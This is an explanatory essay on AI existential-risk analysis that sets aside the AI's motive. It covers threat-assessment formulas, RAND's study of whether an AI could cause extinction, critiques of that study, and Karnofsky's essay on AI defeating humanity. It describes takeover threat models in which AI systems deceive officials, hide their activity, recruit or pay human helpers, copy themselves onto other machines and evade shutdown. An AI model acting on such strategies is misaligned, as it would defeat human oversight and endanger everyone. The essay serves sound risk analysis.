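# Analysing AI attacks on humanity without specifying the AI's motive

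## Two separate questions: would an AI attack, and could it succeed?

Research on existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) concerns the possibility that AI systems could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future from humans. People new to the idea often respond by asking why an AI would want to do that. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute gave a version of this response to the newspaper El País in 2024, saying that if people build a superintelligent system, she does not believe it would fail to care about human values such as the wrongness of killing everyone. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, quote her among several public critics of the subject.

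A common approach is to set the motive aside and ask whether an AI attack could succeed. Holden Karnofsky does this in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He knows that many readers find the idea of AI going to war with humans comical, so he asks them to grant that "for some weird reason" AI systems coordinate to overthrow humanity, and then considers what would happen.

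Strictly speaking, this changes the subject, which can be reasonable. An engineer can work out whether a dam would survive an earthquake of a given size without predicting earthquakes. But the question of why an AI would attack remains unanswered, and a detailed account of how an attack would go can make it seem answered.

### What would count as a catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its own future. Swoboda and colleagues found that critics and proponents in the debate use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" almost interchangeably. They also note that in 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord counted a permanent collapse of civilisation and an unrecoverable dystopia alongside extinction. They propose keeping the term mainly for extinction, because most of the AI discussion is about extinction. The broader sense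 is more useful for thinking about attacks, because an AI that sought control might not need to kill everyone.

Takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control over humanity, whether or not they kill anyone. A takeover that left eight billion people alive would still be an existential catastrophe if those people could never regain control. An AI could also cause human extinction without taking over, for instance if the machines stopped working soon after the people who maintained them died. In the Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky uses the word "defeat" to cover killing people, enslaving them and forcibly containing them, so it includes both extinction and takeover.

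An AI is misaligned when it pursues goals its developers did not intend. This need not involve violence. For example, a chatbot that flatters its users against its developers' wishes is misaligned in a small way. AI-enabled attacks can also happen without misalignment. In misuse, a human deliberately directs an AI to do harm, and the AI may be doing exactly what its operator wants.

A conditional analysis is a study that assumes an attack and examines only whether it would succeed. Two examples are Karnofsky's essay and the RAND Corporation's study of AI and human extinction.

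### Motive, objective, propensity and attempt

The word "want" in "why would it want to?" conflates several things, which a burglary can help distinguish. Suppose a man breaks into a house to steal a painting. His motive is his reason for doing it, perhaps a gambling debt or a grudge against the owner. His objective is the outcome he is after, which is having the painting. The attempt is the actual effort, which starts when he goes to work on the back door. His propensity is how likely he is to make such an attempt when he gets the chance. Someone can have a motive but a low propensity, as many people with gambling debts never burgle a house even when they could. Feasibility is how likely the attempt is to succeed, given his skill and the locks.

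Assessing whether an AI attack could succeed doesn't require knowing why the AI would attack, but it does require some idea of what the AI would be trying to achieve. Similarly, a locksmith can assess a house's security without a theory of why people commit crimes, but he needs some idea of what an intruder would be trying to do. A thief has to get in, find a painting and carry it out undamaged, whereas an arsonist may never have to get in at all, so locks that make the theft nearly hopeless do little to prevent the fire.

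An analyst can leave out an AI's motive but must still specify its objective, because whether an attack is feasible depends on what it is meant to achieve. If the objective is extinction, the AI has to reach every surviving group of people, including the most isolated, and a plan that kills nearly everyone fails. If the objective is control, isolated survivors hardly matter, but the AI has to hold on to power afterwards against people who may resist.

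Choosing an objective also partly constrains the motive. Some objectives make sense for many motives and others for very few, so an analyst who picks extinction as the objective has already narrowed the range of attackers under study, even without mentioning motive.

Propensity deserves separate attention because software runs in many copies, so even a tiny propensity to attack could lead to several attempts. To illustrate with made-up figures, a propensity of one in a million per opportunity would yield about ten attempts across ten million opportunities. Whether any of them would succeed is a question about feasibility, and most might be feeble.

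An AI's motive can be understood as whatever goal explains why it would attack, without assuming an inner life of resentment or ambition. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the philosophical arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini point out that the case for worry requires systems that pursue goals in some sense and are highly capable at tasks useful for gaining power, but does not require them to become conscious or to have humanlike beliefs and desires.

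### Capability and intention in threat assessment

Military and intelligence analysts separated "could they?" from "would they?" long before anyone applied the distinction to AI. The best-known statement comes from the political scientist J. David Singer, who in 1958 wrote it as a formula:

Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability × Estimated Intent

Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces the defence analyst's adage "threat = capability × intent" to Singer's paper. Singer was writing about disarmament, and he used multiplication to make the point that if either factor falls to zero, so does the perceived threat. A state can therefore become less threatening by losing its weapons or its hostility. Singer favoured removing the weapons by transferring them to United Nations custody. Greenhough observes that the Soviet threat instead ended with the fall of the Soviet Union,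 which removed the intent but left the capability.

Singer's formula describes a threat as perceived by officials who have to judge a rival from outside. Both factors are estimates, and the officials can be wrong about either. Governments were already estimating both before Singer wrote the formula. In November 1950 the Central Intelligence Agency set out to estimate "Soviet capabilities and intentions", and British intelligence had organised a 1947 assessment under much the same headings.

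Forty years after Singer, Richard Betts, a scholar of intelligence and warning, illustrated the formula by comparing Britain and France with Libya and Iran. Britain and France could destroy several dozen American cities with the missiles on their submarines, but American warning officers don't worry about this because they know that neither government intends to do it. Betts thought there was reason to fear that Libya and Iran might attempt a nuclear attack if they could, but no reason yet to think that they could.

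Intentions are usually harder to estimate than capabilities. Weapons programmes take years and leave physical traces, whereas a government can change its intentions quickly or lie about them. Around 1950, American and British analysts agreed about the Soviet Union's capabilities but disagreed about its intentions. The Americans inferred these largely from communist ideology, while the British gave more weight to what the Soviet Union had done. Someone estimating what an AI would do can similarly reason from a general theory of goals or from the behaviour of existing systems.

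Given this difficulty, some analysts have come close to estimating capabilities alone. In a 2004 assessment of the threat of bioterrorism in the United States, Richard Pilch began with a formula that included intent and vulnerability as well as capability. He then took American vulnerability as given, judged that nobody could determine intent accurately, and concluded that analysts had to assume it. He ended by asking whether threat simply equals capability. His reasoning was a conditional analysis of human attackers, though he did not call it that.

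In 1978 Raymond Garthoff, writing on how American analysts judged Soviet intentions, called the advice to estimate only capabilities a fallacy. Analysts who followed it tended to overestimate what the Soviet Union would build, because they assumed it would build as much as it could. They also tended to read military development as a sign of hostility. Although they meant to leave intentions out, their estimates of capability included a worst-case guess about them. An analyst who imagines a maximally capable and tireless AI attacker runs some risk of making the same mistake.

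The formula also fits AI imperfectly because it assumes that the analyst knows who the actor is. This was true of nuclear weapons in 1958, when everyone knew which three states had them. It was less true of terrorism. In 2006 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, spoke of more than 1,600 identified individuals who were planning or assisting terrorist acts. The following year her successor reported a larger number and said MI5 believed that about as many again remained unknown to it. The assumption is weaker still in studies of future AI, since the attacker may be a system that nobody has built. The analyst must then stipulate its intentions and, to a large extent, its capabilities.

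For a single possible attack, one can restate Singer's idea in terms of probability:

P(successful attack) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt)

The last term is the probability that an attack succeeds if it is attempted, and it is the only term that a conditional analysis addresses. Suppose a study estimates it at one half. With that same estimate, the chance of a successful attack is one in ten if the chance of an attempt is one in five, but one in two thousand if the chance of an attempt is one in a thousand.

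### Powers and will in the AI literature

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) covers the two questions in separate chapters. In chapter 6, "Cognitive superpowers", Bostrom assumes that a superintelligent agent wants control of the world for some reason and considers whether it could succeed. He credits the agent with exceptional ability at strategy, hacking, social manipulation and technological research, among other things, and sketches how it might use these abilities. He doesn't discuss why it would want control until chapter 7, "The superintelligent will", where he argues that high intelligence can go together with almost any final goal, and that many different goals give an agent reason to seek resources and protect itself. In chapter 8, he combines the two analyses and asks whether disaster is the default outcome.

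Bostrom discusses capability first and then motive. By the end of the sixth chapter of his book, he has described an AI takeover without yet explaining why the AI would attempt one.

In later philosophical work, Bales and colleagues divide the case for concern about power-seeking AI into four questions: why AI systems might seek power, why they might get it, why that would be catastrophic, and why anyone would build and deploy such systems. Only the first is directly about motive. The fourth is about people, and a study of whether an attack could succeed can omit both this question and the AI's motives.

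### Three views of the missing motive

Reasonable people draw different conclusions from this. Three views are common, and they conflict less than they seem to, since a person could hold parts of all three.

On one view, researchers can study feasibility first because it depends largely on facts about the world that they can examine now, such as how widely people are dispersed and how far machines depend on human labour. The goals of unbuilt systems are much harder to examine. If no attacker could cause extinction, an attacker's motive would not matter to anyone worried about extinction. If an attack looked feasible, the research would have identified weaknesses worth repairing against human attackers as well. Karnofsky goes further and holds that the ability to defeat humanity is reason enough for concern, but one can study feasibility first without accepting that.

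Critics answer that a scenario without a motive says little about risk. For example, a study of what missiles from the British and French submarines could do to American cities might be accurate and still not help an American official decide whether to worry. On this view, most of the disagreement about AI is about the probability of an attempt, which a conditional analysis does not address. The researcher Ben Goertzel argued in 2015 that safety will depend on the specific goals that future systems develop, and that human intentions, training methods and the limits of the technology will all constrain those goals. Bales and colleagues agree that arguments about power-seeking would be better if they paid more attention to which goals are likely. The submarine comparison is limited, however, because American officials dismiss the British missiles on the basis of what they know about Britain.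 They have no comparable knowledge of an AI system that does not exist, so they cannot assume that it would have no intention of attacking.

The remaining view is that "would it attack?" is the wrong question, because catastrophe may need no hostile motive. An AI might take resources that people depend on because they are useful for its own ends. This possibility rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that many different final goals give an agent reason to seek power and resources. Such an AI has a motive but no ill will towards humanity. In other cases, the AI doesn't attempt to take anything. Swoboda and colleagues treat accidents and misuse as a separate pathway to extinction from AI systems with goals of their own. People might also hand over power voluntarily because the systems are useful, as a military might when it gives AI control of its drones. Anyone who expects catastrophe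 to happen in one of these ways will think that a study of deliberate attack examines the wrong event, and that a reassuring result from it would be misleading.

How reassuring the obstacles to killing every last person are depends on the type of catastrophe. An accident would face many of the same obstacles as an attack, with no one trying to overcome them. The obstacles are less reassuring in a gradual loss of control, because people would be removing them themselves.

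## RAND's study of whether an AI could cause extinction

The clearest conditional analysis of an AI attack is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published in May 2025 at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation best known for its work on Cold War nuclear strategy. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist, proposed the project and carried it out with an engineer and a mathematician. He described it for general readers in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, where he says he started as a sceptic who found pandemics and nuclear war more real and tangible concerns than AI doom.

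Forecasters often estimate the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at between 0 and 10 per cent. Vermeer's team doubted that such figures help anyone make policy. They set aside whether an AI would try to kill everyone and asked only whether it could succeed, a question they could study with physics, biology and arithmetic.

### The hypothesis and the standard of extinction

The team tried to disprove the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario "in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". Their reasons for the hypothesis were that humans adapt well, are very numerous and live all over the planet.

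No number of failed scenarios could prove this hypothesis, because the next one might work and refute it. The word "conclusively" also makes it hard to refute, since a scenario that might kill everyone doesn't count against it if the experts can't tell. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at five per cent could accept the hypothesis without becoming any less worried, because they aren't claiming to have a conclusive scenario. The team's conclusions about each means of attack are therefore more useful than whether the hypothesis was refuted.

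The RAND researchers defined extinction as the death of every human being, so a global catastrophe or the collapse of society did not count. This is a demanding standard. Vermeer writes that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of the eight billion people alive would leave about 800,000. To leave only 4,000, an attacker would have to kill all but one person in every two million. The last survivors would also be the hardest to kill, since they would be the most remote and would have had the most warning.

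### Nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering

The team examined three threats commonly regarded as existential: nuclear war, biological pathogens and climate change. For climate change, they ended up focusing on malicious geoengineering, a deliberate effort to make the climate unliveable.

The RAND researchers considered several ways in which AI might lead to nuclear war. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), a government might deliberately give AI a role in nuclear decisions, an AI might deceive the officials who make them, or it might gain unauthorised control. The conclusion about extinction is the same in each case, because Vermeer assumes for the sake of argument that the AI could use all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. Even then, the explosions could not reach everyone directly. The fires would put less ash into the air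 than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. The researchers found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons.

This verdict would hold for an attacker of any intelligence, but it depends on the size of today's arsenals and could change if they did. Geist, who also works at RAND, said on a panel covered by The Debrief that existing weapons could probably not cause extinction, but that a country could apparently build an arsenal that plausibly would. In the geoengineering scenario, the team let the AI manufacture what it needed, so it isn't obvious why a nuclear attacker should be limited to existing stocks. Perhaps the reason is that nobody could hide such a build-up. In that case, the main obstacle is keeping the work secret, and the current number of warheads matters less than it seems to.

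The conclusion about pathogens is less settled. In Scientific American, Vermeer calls a pandemic a plausible extinction threat and says that a combination of pathogens could probably approach total lethality. The report is more cautious, saying in passages quoted by The Sociable that the researchers could not determine whether the scenario presents a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out.

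The main obstacle here is that surviving communities would cut themselves off once they understood what was happening, and the AI would have to find them and kill them some other way. By then the pandemic would have killed many of the people who keep power stations and data centres running, and RAND's researchers think the infrastructure AI currently depends on would almost certainly shut down. The AI would probably disable itself before it had killed everyone, unless machines could take over their work.

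Vermeer argues that an AI could not cause extinction by speeding up ordinary global warming, because people would move to wherever they could still live, including the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Enough of these gases would make the whole planet uninhabitable. Living far from other people would not protect anyone from this, though it offers some protection from a bomb or a virus. Vermeer and coauthors call the scenario "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis".

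The obstacle is secrecy. The attacker would have to organise large-scale chemical manufacturing while evading international monitoring, and would also have to disguise the effects. RAND adds that it is unclear how AI would be instrumental, so AI may not contribute much to the scenario that comes closest to refuting the study's hypothesis about it. A government with the same aim and the same factories would pose a similar threat.

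Considering each means separately probably makes extinction look harder than it would be. The authors acknowledge that a capable adversary might combine several methods. How much this helps the attacker depends on whether the same people tend to survive each attack. If two attacks each kill 99 per cent of people, and surviving one has no bearing on surviving the other, together they kill 99.99 per cent and leave 800,000 people alive. In practice the number would probably be higher, since the remoteness that saves a village from one attack may well save it from the other. An attacker could do better by directing the second attack at the survivors of the first, as in the authors' own example.

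### The four requirements

From the scenarios, the authors derived four things that an AI would need in order to cause extinction:

- an objective to cause human extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and don't discover what it is doing
- the ability to keep operating without humans to maintain it.

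Vermeer says the attempt would fail if the AI lacked any one of these. He calls all four of them capabilities, but an objective isn't a capability. A system could have the other three without aiming to kill anyone.

The team set out to ask only whether an AI could cause human extinction, so they had to assume that it was trying to. In one sense, their requirement that the AI have an objective merely repeats this assumption. But they also present it as a finding, that extinction would not be plausible unless an actor intended it. This is a substantive claim about which systems are dangerous, and they can't support it just by examining attempts, because they assumed an attempt from the start.

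The requirement that an AI have the objective of causing extinction leaves open why it would have that objective. It could aim to kill people as an end in itself, because they might switch it off, or because its operator told it to. But how likely an AI is to have the objective at all is a large part of the probability of an attempt, which the study had set aside. Anyone who concludes that extinction is unlikely because an AI would need to meet all four requirements is partly relying on a guess about what objectives AI systems will have. The guess may be right, but nothing in the analysis of warheads or greenhouse gases supports it.

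Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could create an AI that met all four requirements, "perhaps even unintentionally". He points out that developers are already trying to make AI systems more autonomous and have observed a capacity for scheming and deception in them. On his account, the attack would have to be deliberate, but people could create the AI that carried it out by accident.

### Could it happen by accident?

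Vermeer states flatly that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. Each would be immensely difficult to carry out even for an actor who was trying. The report contains the same claim, explicitly limited to the three means the team examined. The claim is more convincing for some of these means than for others.

If launching every nuclear warhead on purpose would not kill everyone, as the team concluded, launching them by mistake would not either. The team also argues persuasively that an accidental release of a pathogen would very likely leave survivors. A virus that escaped from a laboratory could spread around the world, but nobody would then go looking for the people it had missed, which the team thinks extinction would require.

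The argument is weaker for geoengineering. RAND's study argues that nobody could do it unintentionally on the necessary scale, because they would have to hide the work from human observers. But someone can hide an activity without intending its worst consequence. A company that conceals its emissions to avoid a fine doesn't want to poison anyone. Likewise, an AI might conceal a large industrial project because people would stop it, knowing that the project would eventually make the planet uninhabitable and not caring. Extinction would then be neither the AI's objective nor an accident, since the AI would foresee it. The study's contrast between intention and accident omits this case.

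Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, discuss catastrophe without harmful intent at length and give badly specified objectives as one of its causes. They also insist that anyone who predicts extinction must explain why intervention, adaptation and survival would all fail, and that evidence of severe harm is not evidence that they would. Their argument therefore shows that the absence of an extinction objective doesn't rule out extinction, but not that accidental extinction is likely.

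The RAND report itself gives another reason to doubt the no-accident claim. It says that a drastically reduced population would be less resilient to future natural catastrophes, so there could be a high risk of extinction "even with a viable surviving human population". If so, the first disaster wouldn't have to kill everyone, and nobody would have to hunt down the survivors. An accidental nuclear war followed some generations later by a bad volcanic winter could end the species without anyone wanting it to. The no-accident claim is strongest when limited to extinction that follows directly from the original event.

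According to RAND's study, an actor would have to seek extinction. In a case of misuse, that actor is a person, so the AI needs no extinction objective of its own. The other three requirements remain hard to meet, particularly the need to carry on after most people are dead, which would be at least as hard for a human attacker.

### Is the list of means complete?

The most detailed reply to the study came a month later from the Existential Risk Observatory. In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), the organisation first objects that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would confine itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change. It argues that trying to predict the methods of something much cleverer than oneself is not a promising way to do research.

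One workable scenario is enough to show that extinction is possible, but concluding that extinction is very unlikely, or that it could never happen by accident, requires a complete list of scenarios. Sienicki and Sienicki state the general rule that blocking a necessary step lowers the risk from that pathway, but that claims about overall risk require examining the alternative routes.

Probably nobody could complete such a list, because nobody knows how many ways there are to kill everyone, and some of them may depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. Vermeer mentions nanotechnology, which some people expect a superintelligent AI to use, but his team did not examine it, understandably, since there is little to calculate about a weapon nobody has designed. The omission matters more for the AI systems that worry people most, because they might do their own weapons research. Swoboda and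 colleagues explain that scenarios in which an AI adopts goals contrary to human interests typically assume that it can match or surpass humans across a wide range of tasks, and some also assume that it can improve its own abilities.

One response is to look for obstacles that any attacker would face, whatever the weapon. The RAND team identified several of these. People live in a great many places, some of them would isolate themselves, and machines need maintenance. These facts would hamper an attacker with an unfamiliar weapon too, so the team's list of requirements will probably stay useful longer than its list of means. But geoengineering shows the limits of this approach. An attacker who changes the whole environment doesn't need to find anyone, so dispersal is no longer an obstacle. This was true of one of the three means the team studied, and it may be true of others outside the study.

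*TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, classifies threats not by weapon but by whose actions lead to the harm, whether those actors are unified, and whether they act deliberately. A scheme like this covers every possible catastrophe, because someone either acted deliberately or did not. It includes harm from the unanticipated interactions of many AI systems, which none of RAND's scenarios covers. However, it can't be used to estimate how feasible a given catastrophe is. For that, an analyst has to choose a specific means and do the calculations, as the RAND team did, and accept that there may be other means.

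Some readers thought that the burden of proof lay with the critics. One commenter on the post accepted that nobody can reason like a superhuman mind, but pointed out that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools, and asked why the Observatory had not begun by offering a counterexample. The request is fair, because saying that an AI would think of something is not evidence that a workable method exists, and greater intelligence can't create a method that the physical world doesn't allow. However, the lack of a public counterexample is weak evidence of safety, because people who work on these risks have good reason not to publish one.

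### Control instead of extinction

The Observatory also argues that extinction was the wrong threshold for the study to use. People who take power by force seldom kill everyone. In May 1940 German aircraft bombed Rotterdam and killed about 1,150 people, after which the Netherlands, with nine million inhabitants, surrendered. That is about one death for every 7,800 people, whereas the RAND team's standard would require the whole population to die. The Observatory concludes that an AI could gain control of humanity far more easily than it could exterminate everyone.

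Rotterdam does show that a population can give in after losing very few of its members, but the example makes conquest look easier than it was. The Dutch had been fighting for five days, and a German army was already in the country. The figure leaves out everyone who died in the rest of the campaign and everything Germany had spent on its armed forces. An AI would need some equivalent of that army, or people willing to act as one. The example also doesn't show how an attacker could keep control of everyone indefinitely. The occupation ended after five years because powerful countries remained outside it, and a takeover of the whole world would have to leave no such countries.

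The Observatory's argument is stronger when it considers what could follow a takeover. An AI already in control could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time, which undermines most of the obstacles that the RAND team found. It would have less need for secrecy, could keep human maintainers alive until machines replaced them, and could take centuries to find isolated communities. RAND's conclusions about pathogens and geoengineering rest on the assumption that the attacker must act before people can organise against it, and after a takeover it would no longer have to. Whether an AI in control would kill people depends on its motive.

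The Observatory suggests that an AI could get into that position by shaping people's beliefs through the media until they no longer resisted, or by stealing money and hiring them. The Observatory partly misreads the study when it faults the authors for thinking that an AI would need capable robots to carry out a biological attack, since the AI could persuade or pay people to help. In the text that The Sociable quotes, the authors say that an AI would need either human assistance or robots. The need for robots becomes acute only later, when few people are left to hire.

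Another commenter accused the Observatory of moving the goalposts, since RAND had deliberately restricted itself to extinction. RAND was entitled to do so, and the fact that takeover is easier doesn't make its study wrong. But a study of extinction can't support a general conclusion about existential risk, which is broader. Boudreaux, who spoke on the same panel as Geist, said that humans dying is only one form that existential risk from AI could take, according to The Debrief. The form that worried him was people ceasing to engage in meaningful activity or to connect with one another. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, other RAND researchers (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) treat loss of control as a problem for emergency planners.

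Vermeer and his colleagues clearly answer whether an AI could kill everyone with today's nuclear arsenals, but they say very little about whether humanity could lose its future to AI, because most of the ways that might happen fall outside their scenarios.

The Observatory criticises the study but agrees with its focus on what AI could do rather than on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. It argues that once AI is capable enough to take control, the risk exists whether the danger comes from misaligned systems or from malicious people. This argument conflicts with the study's list of requirements, which includes an objective as well as three abilities. If the list is right, capability alone is not enough to produce an attack, and the Observatory has to assume that at least one of the many systems or users will supply the objective.

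### What the authors recommend

Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development as a precaution against extinction. In Scientific American he argues that a shutdown would make sense only if people cared little about the benefits of AI, but that they care a great deal and shouldn't give those benefits up to avoid a "potential but highly uncertain catastrophe". He recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance. He also supports AI safety research, which he thinks is worthwhile even for people who don't believe in the extinction risk, because it also reduces smaller but more certain harms.

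His measures on gases and pandemics follow fairly directly from the analysis. They would make an attack harder for any attacker, human or artificial, and their value is clear without a theory of AI motives. The case for cutting nuclear arsenals is less direct, because the team found no plausible way to cause extinction with them. It makes more sense if an attacker might combine methods, or if smaller arsenals now make it less likely that someone will build the much larger ones Geist described. There are also good reasons to reduce nuclear arsenals that are unrelated to extinction.

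Vermeer's case against a shutdown does not follow from the analysis, though he may be right that halting AI development would be a mistake. Deciding whether the benefits of AI are worth the risk requires some idea of how large the risk is, which depends on how likely an AI is to attempt to cause extinction. The team chose not to estimate that likelihood. "Highly uncertain" could describe a risk of one in ten or one in a million, and a reasonable person might well treat these differently. The decision also requires counting catastrophes that fall short of extinction, since a shutdown would prevent those as well.

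The Existential Risk Observatory criticises the recommendations from the other direction. It points out that the study treated two of the routes to nuclear war, deception and unauthorised control, as serious risks, and dismissed them as existential threats only because a single nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. It calls the study's position "wait and see" and irresponsible. That description is unfair, because the study recommends fewer warheads, tighter controls on dangerous gases and more safety research now. But the Observatory is right that a war that killed most of humanity would be worth great effort to prevent, even if a few hundred thousand people survived.

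## Is the ability to defeat humanity reason enough for concern?

Holden Karnofsky argued earlier than the Existential Risk Observatory that a capable enough AI is a danger whatever its goals. His essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes in 2022, three years before the RAND study, argues that anyone who believes AI could defeat humanity should already worry about misaligned AI, even before analysing how or why an AI might form goals of its own. He left those questions to later posts rather than dismissing them as unimportant.

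He adds in a footnote the condition that the reader must also accept other claims from his series of essays, such as that people could build AI this century that does most of what humans do to advance science and technology.

### Several hundred million copies

Karnofsky thinks a superintelligent system like Bostrom's could defeat humanity, but that AI would be dangerous even without superintelligence. He imagines AI systems that can do what a skilled person could do remotely from a computer. These systems unite against humanity and win because they have greater numbers and resources.

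He estimates their numbers from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train a system that could match human intellectual work, and how much it would take to run one. Training takes far more. Karnofsky assumes about 10^30 arithmetic operations for training and 10^14 operations per second for running a single copy:

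10^30 operations ÷ 10^14 operations per second = 10^16 seconds ≈ 300 million years

The computing power used to create the system could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That is over a hundred times the size of the United States armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky regards this number as a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more computers and research ways to run more copies on the same hardware.

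The number of copies depends on the ratio of the computing power needed for training to that needed to run a copy, and both figures are very uncertain. Karnofsky's figure for running a copy is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. If running a copy took ten times as much computing power and training took no more, there would be about 30 million copies. However, he chose both figures to suit a system that arrives early, around 2036, and he says Cotra's central assumptions would give more copies than his own. A commenter on his forum repost of the Cold Takes essay warned that Cotra's estimates could be wrong by orders of magnitude.

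Another commenter asked who would pay for the copies, since a developer that had spent 99 per cent of its budget renting computers for training could not afford to run many afterwards. The reply was that a developer with such a valuable system could probably raise as much money again, and that computing would soon become cheaper anyway. This seems right, so the objection is only a reason to expect a delay before the copies become numerous.

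Having many copies doesn't guarantee that the AIs would win, since people could switch off the computers they run on. Karnofsky replies that the AIs could hide what they were doing, recruit human allies and acquire computers that their opponents didn't control. He admits that his account is speculative and says the danger doesn't depend on any particular route. His conclusion depends on both the arithmetic about copies and the claim that they could escape being shut down, and the claim is harder to check than the arithmetic.

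The argument also depends on the AIs acting together. One commenter asked why they would, when even a small difference in goals might lead two powerful systems to stop cooperating. Another asked why AIs built in different places for different purposes wouldn't have goals as diverse as people's. The reply was that the essay only covered what would happen if AIs were trying to defeat humanity, and that AIs developed by very similar processes could well share goals, or find it easier to coordinate with each other than with humans.

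This is a fair defence of the essay's scope. But whether AI systems would coordinate depends partly on what they want, so Karnofsky's premise already assumes something about their motives. A reader persuaded by him accepts that humanity would probably lose to a coordinated attack by AI systems across the world, including many that people were relying on for help. Such an attack is more likely to succeed than an attack by one system or a few, but less likely to happen.

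Karnofsky does consider a world with very few AIs, in which people have restricted human-level systems to a tiny share of the available computers. A single AI that got loose could copy itself onto all the other machines, a situation he describes with the researcher Carl Shulman's phrase "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". In this scenario, only one AI has to try to defeat humanity, but it starts with almost no resources.

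### The burden of proof

Karnofsky points out that few things could end human civilisation if they tried. If people are going to build one, he thinks they should ask why it wouldn't be dangerous, rather than why it would be. Civilisation has lasted for thousands of years, so natural disasters big enough to end it must be rare. He worries more about something with human-like skills that could outnumber humans, because there is no long record of people surviving it.

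A participant in an online discussion thought this avoided the real question. They had asked why an AI indifferent to human wellbeing would decide to kill everyone, and someone had referred them to Karnofsky. They replied that Karnofsky assumes malicious AIs without explaining the malice, then shows how such AIs would win.

This criticism has little force against Karnofsky, who says openly that he is making the assumption, but it does apply to anyone who uses his essay to explain why an AI would attack. The essay is still somewhat relevant to that question. An indifferent AI might leave people alive because it needs them to run the power stations. If Karnofsky is right that AIs could set up on their own, that reason disappears, though the AI would still need a reason to attack.

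Nuclear-armed states are a useful test of Karnofsky's question because they too could do enormous harm. The RAND team doubted that existing arsenals could kill everyone, but those arsenals could certainly kill a great many people. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945.

As Betts observed, American officials don't fear French missiles, because they know that France has no intention of firing them at American cities. France also has reasons to hold back. Its leaders would have to live in the world they had wrecked, other states could retaliate, and the people ordered to carry out an attack might refuse. An analyst couldn't infer France's intentions or these constraints from the number of warheads it has.

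However, the record of restraint is less reassuring than it looks. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and they have had them for a combined total of roughly 500 years. If each of those years had carried the same independent chance of an all-out nuclear attack, 500 years without one would be compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a chance as high as about 0.6 per cent per state per year, or about 5 per cent a year for all nine together. The years are not really independent, and the real chance may be far lower, but the record alone is not enough to establish that it is.

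It also matters why an actor has held back. Attacks on American nuclear sites had been rare, and some officials wanted to lower the estimated frequency of attack accordingly. *Frequency of attack and the safeguards and security risk evaluation process*, a conference paper by engineers at the consulting firm Ogden Environmental and Energy Services, argues that attacks were rare because the sites' protection deterred potential attackers, not because they lacked interest. If that is right, cutting the protection in response to the low number of attacks would remove what was keeping them rare.

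Nuclear-armed states are in a similar position, since each has reason to expect that an attack on another would be ruinous for itself. Their restraint is therefore weak evidence of how they would behave if they could attack and win unharmed. Karnofsky similarly thinks that malicious AIs would mostly avoid isolated, hopeless attacks until they saw a real chance of success, as people who mean to overthrow a government do. If he is right, good behaviour from AI systems that had no chance of winning would not be strong evidence of how systems that did have a chance would behave.

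Overall, the comparison supports Karnofsky's stated conclusion that people should feel very nervous, since governments have good reason to negotiate arms control treaties even with rivals they don't expect to attack them. The comparison doesn't support the stronger conclusion that AI would probably attack if it could, which a reader could easily take from the essay.

### The missing step in numbers

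Karnofsky gives reasons to think that an attack would succeed. To get from there to the probability of a catastrophe, one has to multiply by the chance of an attempt, as in the formula based on Singer's, and add the chance of a catastrophe that happens without one. Let A be an attempt by AI systems to defeat humanity during some period, such as this century. Let E be an existential catastrophe caused by AI in the same period. Then:

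P(E) = P(A) × P(E | A) + P(not A) × P(E | not A)

Here P(E | A) is the probability of a catastrophe if there is an attempt, and P(E | not A) is the probability if there isn't. The formula is a standard rule of probability and doesn't depend on any assumptions about AI.

If a catastrophe requires an attempt, P(E | not A) is zero, so P(E) = P(A) × P(E | A). Since P(A) can't be more than 1, P(E) can't be more than P(E | A), so a study of feasibility gives an upper bound on the risk. The following figures are invented to illustrate this.

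| Chance of an attempt | Chance of catastrophe if there is an attempt | Chance of catastrophe if there is no attempt | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| anything up to 1 | 0.01 | 0 | at most 1% |
| 0.001 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.08% |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 | 24% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 4.6% |

If an attempt would have only a 1 per cent chance of success, the total risk is at most 1 per cent, even if an attempt is certain. People who disagree completely about AI motives must still accept this limit. But if an attempt would have an 80 per cent chance of success, the total risk is 0.08 per cent when the chance of an attempt is 0.1 per cent, and 24 per cent when it is 30 per cent. These totals differ by a factor of 300, and studying feasibility can't help anyone choose between them.

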